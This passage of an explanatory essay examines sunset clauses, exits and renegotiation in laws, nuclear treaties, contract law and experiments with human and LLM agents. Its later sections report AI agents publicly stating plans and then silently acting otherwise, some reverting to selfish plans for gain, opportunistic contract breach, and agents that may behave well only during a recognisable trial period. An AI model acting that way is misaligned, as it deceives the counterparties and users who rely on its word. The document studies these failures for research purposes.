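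Terrorism insurance fits the critics' claim better. After the 2001 attacks, which cost insurers an estimated $30 billion to $60 billion, companies began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Congress passed a three-year scheme to share future losses about 15 months later, when the private market had partly recovered. Congress still extended the scheme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

A sunset review can succeed even when lawmakers renew the law. *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* points out that Congress added privacy protections when it renewed the Patriot Act powers in 2006. The end date gave critics of the powers a chance to change them.

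### Do end dates help lobbyists?

An end date gives lobbyists a reason to return, but a shorter law is also worth less to them, so they need not pay more in total. Suppose a tax break is worth 1 a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's. A permanent tax break is worth 10 to the industry now, and a five-year one about 4.1. If the industry paid full value for a five-year tax break and for every renewal, its payments would be spread over time but would also be worth 10 now.

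However, more groups can afford to lobby at a price of 4.1 than at 10, which could increase total spending on lobbying. Legislators can also have leverage, because they can keep asking for support from an industry that fears losing its tax break. Repeated dealings do benefit the public in one way, because legislators can punish a lobbyist who misled them last time.

An end date also lets today's legislators decide what their successors will have to discuss. In 1992, expiring laws significantly limited the agenda choices of about 56% of committee chairs in Congress. An end date helps anyone who wants a law debated again, including its opponents.

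### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each time, members of both parties pressed for stronger privacy protections. Many of them want to require officials to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages.

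In 2026, supporters of a warrant rule for a U.S. surveillance power used its expiry deadline to hold out for the rule. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), a post for a digital rights group that supports the rule, describes an overnight standoff in April that ended in a ten-day extension. More short extensions followed. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) then reported signs of progress towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant rule.

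That progress ended when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. ABC News reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) that the last attempts at an extension failed with opposition from both parties. On 11 June, the day before the deadline, Trump named someone else as permanent director but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while". The law then lapsed for the first time.

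The surveillance did not have to stop, because a court authorises the collection for a year at a time and its approval remains valid if the law expires. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that agencies could continue until 17 March 2027. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress took over. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms.

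The end date therefore gave opponents leverage, which they used to seek a warrant rule and to protest an appointment. The nine months of continued collection reduced the danger of a sudden gap but also made it easier for both sides to let the deadline pass. The same trade-off applies to any commitment that winds down gradually.

### Two nuclear treaties

States also use end dates when they are unsure how an agreement will turn out. Gersen cites a 2001 model by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos in which uncertainty can lead states to try an agreement for a limited term, learn who gains from it, and then renegotiate. In 2005 Koremenos tested this idea on a random sample of treaties about security, economics, the environment and human rights. Limited terms were more common when states faced more uncertainty and disliked risk more, and less common when a limited term would have serious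 drawbacks.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would meet to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Before the 1995 conference, the United States and other nuclear powers campaigned to extend it indefinitely. Some states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would let them demand more progress on disarmament.

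The members made the treaty permanent without a vote. In return, the states that had wanted more leverage got a set of disarmament goals, a stronger review every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In effect, they exchanged a sunset clause for a review clause. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty stayed in force. Its permanence protected the ban on new nuclear states, but it also meant that states unhappy with the pace of disarmament could no longer threaten to withhold renewal. They could still leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would in 2003.

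New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It came into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. In early 2021, days before the deadline, the two countries extended it for the full five years, to February 2026. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

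The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. For the first time in decades, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

The end date explains only part of the outcome, since Russia had stopped taking part in inspections long before it. But the renewal rules made the treaty harder to save. In 2021 the American president could agree to the extension without a new Senate vote. After that extension, the countries needed a new treaty, which would require the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The NPT's members had a simpler task in 1995, because their treaty already allowed them to extend it indefinitely.

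### Leaving decisions for later

Lawyers have other ways to keep an agreement workable when circumstances change, and O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* examines five of them for agreements made before advanced AI and meant to last beyond it. The parties may not know which future will occur or be able to list the possible ones, and the actual future may be unfamiliar to them. O'Keefe suggests that they now agree to be bound by certain later decisions and set standards for making those decisions.

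An option is the simplest tool. A landowner might offer to sell a plot for $5,000 and charge $100 to keep the offer open for 30 days. The buyer can investigate before deciding, but can only accept or decline the offer. An option therefore helps with a known choice but does little when something happens that neither side imagined. The parties could add flexibility by giving one side an option to reopen talks after a specified event.

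Courts can release a party when an event makes a basic assumption of the contract false. If rebels unexpectedly threaten to sink every ship bound for a port, a carrier need not sail there, because the voyage would endanger lives. But if the Suez Canal closes and a 10,000-mile voyage becomes a 13,000-mile one, the carrier must still deliver at the agreed price, because the change only makes the voyage more expensive.

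Treaty law has a similar rule for a fundamental change of circumstances, but it is much harder to use. The change must be unforeseen, must affect an essential basis of the states' consent, and must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. O'Keefe quotes a 2004 review that found no state had ever won a court case with this argument. States that expect AI to transform their situation would be unwise to rely on this rule instead of writing an exit clause into the treaty.

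Parties can also use a broad standard instead of a precise rule. A contract might excuse delays caused by events outside a party's control, or require a distributor to use its "best efforts" to sell a product. A court needs some benchmark to judge whether a party has met the standard. An American court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because the publishing industry had recognised practices. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, since nothing showed how hard they had to try.

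A duty to renegotiate has a similar weakness, because the parties can talk in good faith and still fail to agree. O'Keefe suggests making the default outcome unfavorable to a party that has grown stronger in the meantime, for example by requiring it to pay heavily if talks fail, to offset its advantage. The parties would have to word that penalty carefully, because the weaker side could otherwise profit by refusing every offer.

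The last tool is to let a third party decide. Using an expert is usually quick and cheap, but enforcing the decision may require a court case or arbitration, whereas an arbitrator's award is directly enforceable. Boards of experts, common on large construction projects, follow the work from the start and can settle disputes before they grow. O'Keefe warns against naming an individual expert years in advance, because that person may die, retire or develop a conflict of interest. Naming a body to choose someone when needed is safer. For an agreement about advanced AI, the parties would also need to consider whether that body will still exist and be independent of them.

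### What changes for AI agents

A sunset clause gives a law a second opinion partly because elections change the legislators who review it. If an AI agent reviews its own commitment with the same model and the same information, it will probably repeat any mistake it made, so a useful review needs new evidence or a different reviewer. But if the agent's owner has replaced the model, the new one may drop a promise that the counterparty was relying on. Legislators also risk having a later majority undo their work, and lobbyists pay less for a law they expect to be short-lived. Counterparties will probably place less value on an agent's promises too if they expect a later model to drop them.

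Software would make renewal much less work. Texas reviews most agencies about once every 12 years, whereas two agents could review a contract every hour, so they would be less likely to let a good agreement lapse for lack of time. In the data-sharing example, though, B could still refuse to renew unless A paid, and could repeat the demand every hour. With very short terms, cooperation could turn into constant negotiation. The agents could avoid this by setting a minimum length for renewals and agreeing on each renewal well before the old term ends.

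Agents may also behave differently because they know a commitment is temporary. A supplier's agent on a 30-day trial has a strong incentive to deliver on time until the customer makes the contract permanent. Temporary tax breaks distort behaviour in the same way, and the distortion may be worse if the agent can recognise the trial and plan around it. Random checks after the renewal would give better evidence of the agent's reliability than a perfect record before it.

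Code also applies an end date literally. A court can decide what should happen to unfinished business, but a smart contract that stops at midnight may leave a refund due at 12:01 unpaid. In the Bankruptcy Act of 1800, Congress allowed cases already under way to finish after the law expired. A contract between AI agents could likewise refuse new orders after its end date but complete existing ones. It would need a deadline for finishing those orders, or one agent could extend the commitment on its own by placing a very long order just before the end date.

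Legal standards are harder to copy. A program can check whether a payment arrived by Tuesday, but a judge has to decide whether a supplier used its best efforts. The parties could appoint an AI model to judge this, as the family and the travel agency did for hotel ratings in the earlier example. They would have to fix the model's version as well as the standard, since an update could change the contract's meaning without either party's agreement. But a fixed model may understand new circumstances no better than the agents did when they signed.

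## Experiments with contracts among people and AI agents

The effect of an end date or an exit is hard to isolate in laws and treaties because so much else changes at the same time. Laboratory experiments can hold other conditions fixed.

### What flexibility costs between people

In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) tested whether keeping a contract flexible has a downside. Each session had 14 buyers and 14 sellers, who traded for 15 periods in groups of two buyers and two sellers. The groups changed every period, which made it hard to build a reputation. The product cost the seller 20 to make in four cases out of five and 80 otherwise, and both sides learned the cost only after signing.

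The buyer chose between a rigid contract, which fixed a single price, and a flexible one, which fixed only the lowest price. Under the flexible contract, the buyer picked the actual price, up to 140, after learning the cost. An auction between the two sellers set the fixed or lowest price, starting at 35 and rising until one of them accepted. A rigid price never covered the high cost, so when the cost was high under a rigid contract, no trade took place and each side got 10.

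Once the price was known, the seller could deliver normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality cost the seller an extra 5, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. With such sellers, the flexible contract is better for the buyer. A buyer with a flexible contract who pays 35 when the seller's cost is low and 80 when it is high would earn 96 on average, compared with 86 under a rigid contract.

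Buyers earned more with rigid contracts than with flexible ones. Sellers almost never cut quality under a rigid contract but often did under a flexible one, especially when the price was low. Buyers also paid noticeably more under flexible contracts. Even at the same price, low quality in 31% of the low-cost trades would be enough to cancel the flexible contract's advantage of 10.

Fehr and colleagues favour Hart and Moore's suggestion that people judge an outcome against what their contract allowed. A seller whose contract fixes the price at 40 expects 40, but one whose contract allows anything from 40 to 140 may hope for 80 and feel cheated by 50. Sellers cut quality less when the experimenters narrowed the price range. When the experimenters removed the auction, sellers cut quality under rigid contracts too, so people seem to accept a fixed price partly because competition set it.

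Nobody in that experiment could change a contract after signing. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later ran an experiment, reported in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, in which the buyer could replace the contract after learning the cost, whether or not the seller agreed. This rule is harsher than renegotiation, which requires the seller's consent.

How sellers reacted depended on what the buyer did with this power:

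| What the buyer did with a rigid contract | How sellers reacted |
|---|---|
| Kept the price when the cost was low | Cut quality no more often than when revision was impossible |
| Raised the price to cover a high cost | Cut quality in some cases, but the trade was still worthwhile |
| Lowered the price to keep more of the gain | Cut quality often |

When contracts could be revised, buyers earned significantly more with rigid contracts than with flexible ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the standard theory of renegotiation, which holds that the parties lose nothing by writing a later deal into the first contract. The buyer could reach the same prices either way, but a price range in the contract gave sellers hope of a higher price, while a fixed price that the buyer changed only when necessary did not. Buyers could also announce in advance, without binding themselves, what they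 would pay in each case. These announcements reduced quality-cutting only moderately, and flexible contracts still earned buyers no more than rigid ones on average.

End dates affect people's behaviour too. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker reported in 1988 that laboratory bargainers tended to settle in the last seconds before a deadline, which suggests that a longer negotiating period may mostly postpone the deal. The deadline applied to the talks, not to a commitment that either side had made, so the finding does not show how people treat a promise that is about to expire.

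### The same contract between AI agents

People who feel cheated will pay to retaliate, which protects the other terms of a contract. AI agents may not retaliate in this way. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as buyers and sellers to repeat an experiment that Hoppe and Schmitz had run with people.

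In the game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine to one buyer's needs. This raises the machine's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else wants the machine. If the buyer names the price afterwards, a seller that has already paid for the adaptation will accept even $1,000, so the seller has no reason to adapt the machine.

One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase the machine for $15,000. If no other sale is possible, the buyer will use the option on an adapted machine but not on an ordinary one, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting the machine. If the buyer can turn down the option and then make a lower offer, the seller faces the original problem again. The table shows how often sellers adapted the machine.

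| Contract | Pairs of people | Pairs of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, with no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, with a new offer allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

Between people, an option that the buyer could get around was still much better than no contract. The people had played with the same numbers, but in euros rather than thousands of dollars, so their option price was €15. Hoppe and Schmitz thought that this price had become a benchmark for what each side felt entitled to. The option price had no such effect on the AI agents, and neither did merely mentioning $15,000 as a common price. When asked what they would pay for a machine that the seller had already adapted, no AI buyers offered more than $1,000 at these values.

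The agents had been told to maximize profit, but sellers in a further experiment made the same choices about adapting the machine without that instruction, so it does not explain the result. When the researchers set the option price low enough for the buyer to want even an ordinary machine, adapting it would only have added to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers did so, which shows that they were not just repeating a textbook answer about options.

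Every game in which the buyer was free to name a price ended in a sale, although the AI sellers could have punished a low offer by refusing it, as people sometimes do. A buyer's agent therefore risked nothing by lowering the price, whereas the human buyers in the earlier experiment risked getting low quality.

The comparison is limited because the human and AI games used different procedures, only two models took part, and each game was a single encounter with all the payoffs stated. A seller that expected to meet the buyer again, or could warn others about it, might have behaved differently. But for one-off deals between agents like these, a contract that rules out a second offer is safer if the parties can enforce that rule.

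### Contracts that agents write for themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents negotiate their own contract terms. Two copies of the same model each try to cross a small board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. Each gets 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip left over. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four Llama and Qwen models on 80 boards. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

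Without a contract, an agent could promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then not pay. On average, agents failed to make about 32% of these promised payments, either because they refused or had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

In the most successful kind of contract, the agents discussed which squares each would pay for, and another model turned their agreement into a list in code. If both accepted the list, the game moved the chips automatically. An agent that could not pay what it owed scored 0. These contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

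A looser kind of contract did worse than having none on the boards where neither agent could finish alone.

| Contract | Both agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| List of squares in code | 79% |
| The agents' conversation, interpreted by a judge model | 46% |

Loose and coded contracts both covered roughly 1.3 squares per agent, but each agent needed help with two, so the agents had to make further deals during the game. They accepted 1.4 such deals per game under a coded contract and only 0.7 under a loose one. Agents that turned down a deal under a loose contract nearly always gave the contract as their reason, even though it was not enough to get them to the goal. A right to amend a contract is of little use to an agent that doesn't notice the contract is incomplete.

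On boards where only one agent could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's score. A more capable agent in the stronger position might demand a payment or refuse to sign. Once both agents had accepted a contract, neither could leave or change it. Wyse and colleagues list renegotiation and penalties for defection among topics for future work.

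In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and kept commitments as short as possible. They trained agents by trial and error instead of prompting a language model. At each step, every agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed, and decides whether to commit. The agents must do what they proposed only if all of them commit; otherwise, each is free to do anything.

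In the earlier data-sharing game, each agent gets 2 if both share and 0 if neither does. If both propose to share but one then declines, its partner is also released and both withhold, so the agent that declined gets 0 instead of 2. This holds in every round, including the last, so cooperation doesn't break down as the end approaches. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma under these rules. In several harder games, their agents earned significantly more than agents that learned independently, that signed contracts to transfer rewards, or that had a mediator to advise them.

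Under this scheme, a mistaken commitment binds an agent for only one step, after which the agents can make new proposals. But the scheme is better suited to exchanges in which both sides act at once. For example, a commitment that ends today doesn't protect a buyer who pays today for a delivery next week.

### Promises that agents drop without saying so

Many agents have no contract and rely on what they tell each other. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of agents that drew on a shared stock of resources for their own private projects. Each agent sent up to five messages, and then both chose their purchases at the same time. If together they asked for more of any resource than there was, neither got anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds each.

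Each model could find the best joint plan when working alone with full information. Pairs of agents often failed to reach it, though talking helped considerably. When their goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% for pairs that could not.

In 17.1% of all rounds, an agent publicly said what it would do and then did something materially different without warning its partner. This happened in 41.7% of the rounds in which the agents asked for too much, but in only 7.4% of those in which they achieved the best joint result. Another language model identified these cases, and it agreed reasonably well with human judges on a sample of 40 rounds. It also counted fairly soft statements, such as an agent saying it was "leaning toward" a resource, so the 17.1% figure is not the rate at which agents break firm promises.

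An agent could have changed its plan without penalty by telling its partner before it bought anything, and the partner could then have adjusted. Some agents seem to have forgotten the deal. In their private reasoning, they worked out a purchase from scratch and didn't mention the split they had proposed. Others made a deal, then went back to a more selfish plan when they noticed that it would benefit them more. Letting an agent withdraw without penalty helps its partner only if the agent announces that it is withdrawing.

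The agents also kept plans they should have changed. When a plan had worked but could have been improved, 29.2% of pairs repeated it unchanged in the next round. In a follow-up with one pair of models, better information alone did not help agents revise or keep their commitments. When each agent could see the other's projects from the start, pairs stuck with an inferior plan more often (46.7%, up from 23.1%), and agents abandoned what they had said about as often as before (13.8%, down from 14.8%). Software could help by comparing an agent's final action with its stated plan and requiring the agent to tell the counterparty about any difference.

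Forgetting is a less likely explanation for a breach when breaking the contract is profitable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on supply contracts written in ordinary language. It compares them with three calculated strategies: complying throughout, complying until the other side breaks the contract, and not engaging at all. A supplier whose customer keeps paying on schedule profits most by doing nothing. Yao, Yang and colleagues describe the results as a mixture of efficient agreements and opportunistic breach.

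### Will models advise an irreversible commitment?

An AI system may also be asked to recommend a commitment or design one for a successor. The Center on Long-Term Risk is testing whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It is particularly concerned about commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement later.

DiGiovanni lists several failures to look for. A model might propose such a commitment itself, or go along with a user who asks for one. It might fail to suggest an alternative when one is clearly suitable. It might misunderstand the alternative, or be far too confident about questions that experts still dispute. It might also fail to find out more before a high-stakes decision, even when it has the time and tools to do so.

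Researchers could have a model write instructions for a delegate that must demand 60% of a resource, then check whether the instructions allow renegotiation after a refusal.

The plan is to start with conversations, move on to language models that negotiate through delegates, and then use more realistic simulated environments. The tests will also check whether giving a model reading material on the subject improves its answers. In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it had posted a brief report on its first tests and that a staff shortage was holding back the work. The update gave no failure rates. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, then set out a workflow for further tests and roughly defined what should count as a clear failure.

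The first aim is to find unambiguous examples of the problem, which would not show how common it is. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how far findings about today's models apply to later ones. A model's advice in a conversation may also differ from what it does when it controls a binding commitment.

### An experiment that would compare the exits

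None of these experiments let agents choose an end date for their commitments, and they differed in what else they allowed.

| Experiment | How long a commitment lasted | Could an agent leave? | Could the terms change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and colleagues, first experiment | One trade | No | Only within a flexible contract's price range |
| Fehr and colleagues, revision | One trade | The buyer could replace the contract for free | Yes, if the buyer wished |
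| Yao, Yang and colleagues | One sale | The buyer could decline the option | In one version, if the seller accepted a new offer |
| Wyse and colleagues | One game | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | One step | Only before everyone had committed | At the next step |
| Yao, Zou and Hawkins | Usually one round | Yes, for free | Yes, by talking |

Only the machine-adapting game compared AI agents with and without renegotiation while keeping the rest of the contract the same. The closest example of a paid exit is a task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of games for testing the social behaviour of AI agents. Both sides put down a deposit of 2 before they cooperate, and an agent that breaks the agreement loses it. Because the deposit is fixed, the task cannot show how the size of a penalty affects trust.

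A direct comparison could extend the machine-adapting game. Suppose the buyer promises to pay 15 (in thousands of dollars) for an adapted machine, and a log proves whether the seller has adapted it. The seller has five rounds in which to do so. In one game out of five, the buyer learns afterwards that it no longer needs a machine. Each group of agents would play under a different rule:

| Scheme | Rule for the buyer's promise |
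|---|---|
| Fixed end date | It lapses after round 3 |
| End date chosen later | The buyer names the last round after round 2 |
| Revision after a discovery | A judge releases the buyer from it if something happens that the buyer had not considered |
| Waiting period | The buyer can withdraw it for free until the end of round 2 |
| Paid exit | The buyer can leave by paying the seller 4, 9 or 15 |
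| Renegotiation | Both can agree on a new price at any time |

One more group would play with no promise, and another with a promise that nobody could change. The experimenters could judge credibility by how often the seller adapts the machine, and protection by how much the buyer loses when its need disappears. They could also count how often a buyer that still wants the machine uses the exit only to get a lower price. To test the discovery rule, some games would need to include an event that the instructions never mentioned.

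The paid exit gives clear predictions for agents that follow the payoffs as closely as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did. Suppose a buyer who leaves can still offer 1 for the machine, and a seller who doesn't adapt it also gets 1.

| Penalty | What a buyer that still wants the machine does | Seller's profit from adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Leaves and offers 1 | −3 |
| 9 | Leaves and offers 1 | 2 |
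| 15 | Keeps its promise | 7 |

The seller should adapt the machine if the penalty is 9 or 15, but not if it is 4. A penalty of 9 would save the buyer 6 when the buyer no longer needed the machine, but would also let the buyer cut the price from 15 to 10 whenever it liked. People might behave differently, since some buyers would feel bound by the original price and some sellers would refuse an insulting offer. The experiment should therefore include people as well as AI agents, and the same partners should meet again in some games.

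Testing threats would need a separate game, such as Chicken, because the seller in this game wants the buyer's promise to last, but someone who is threatened gains by waiting for the threat to expire or by staging a discovery.
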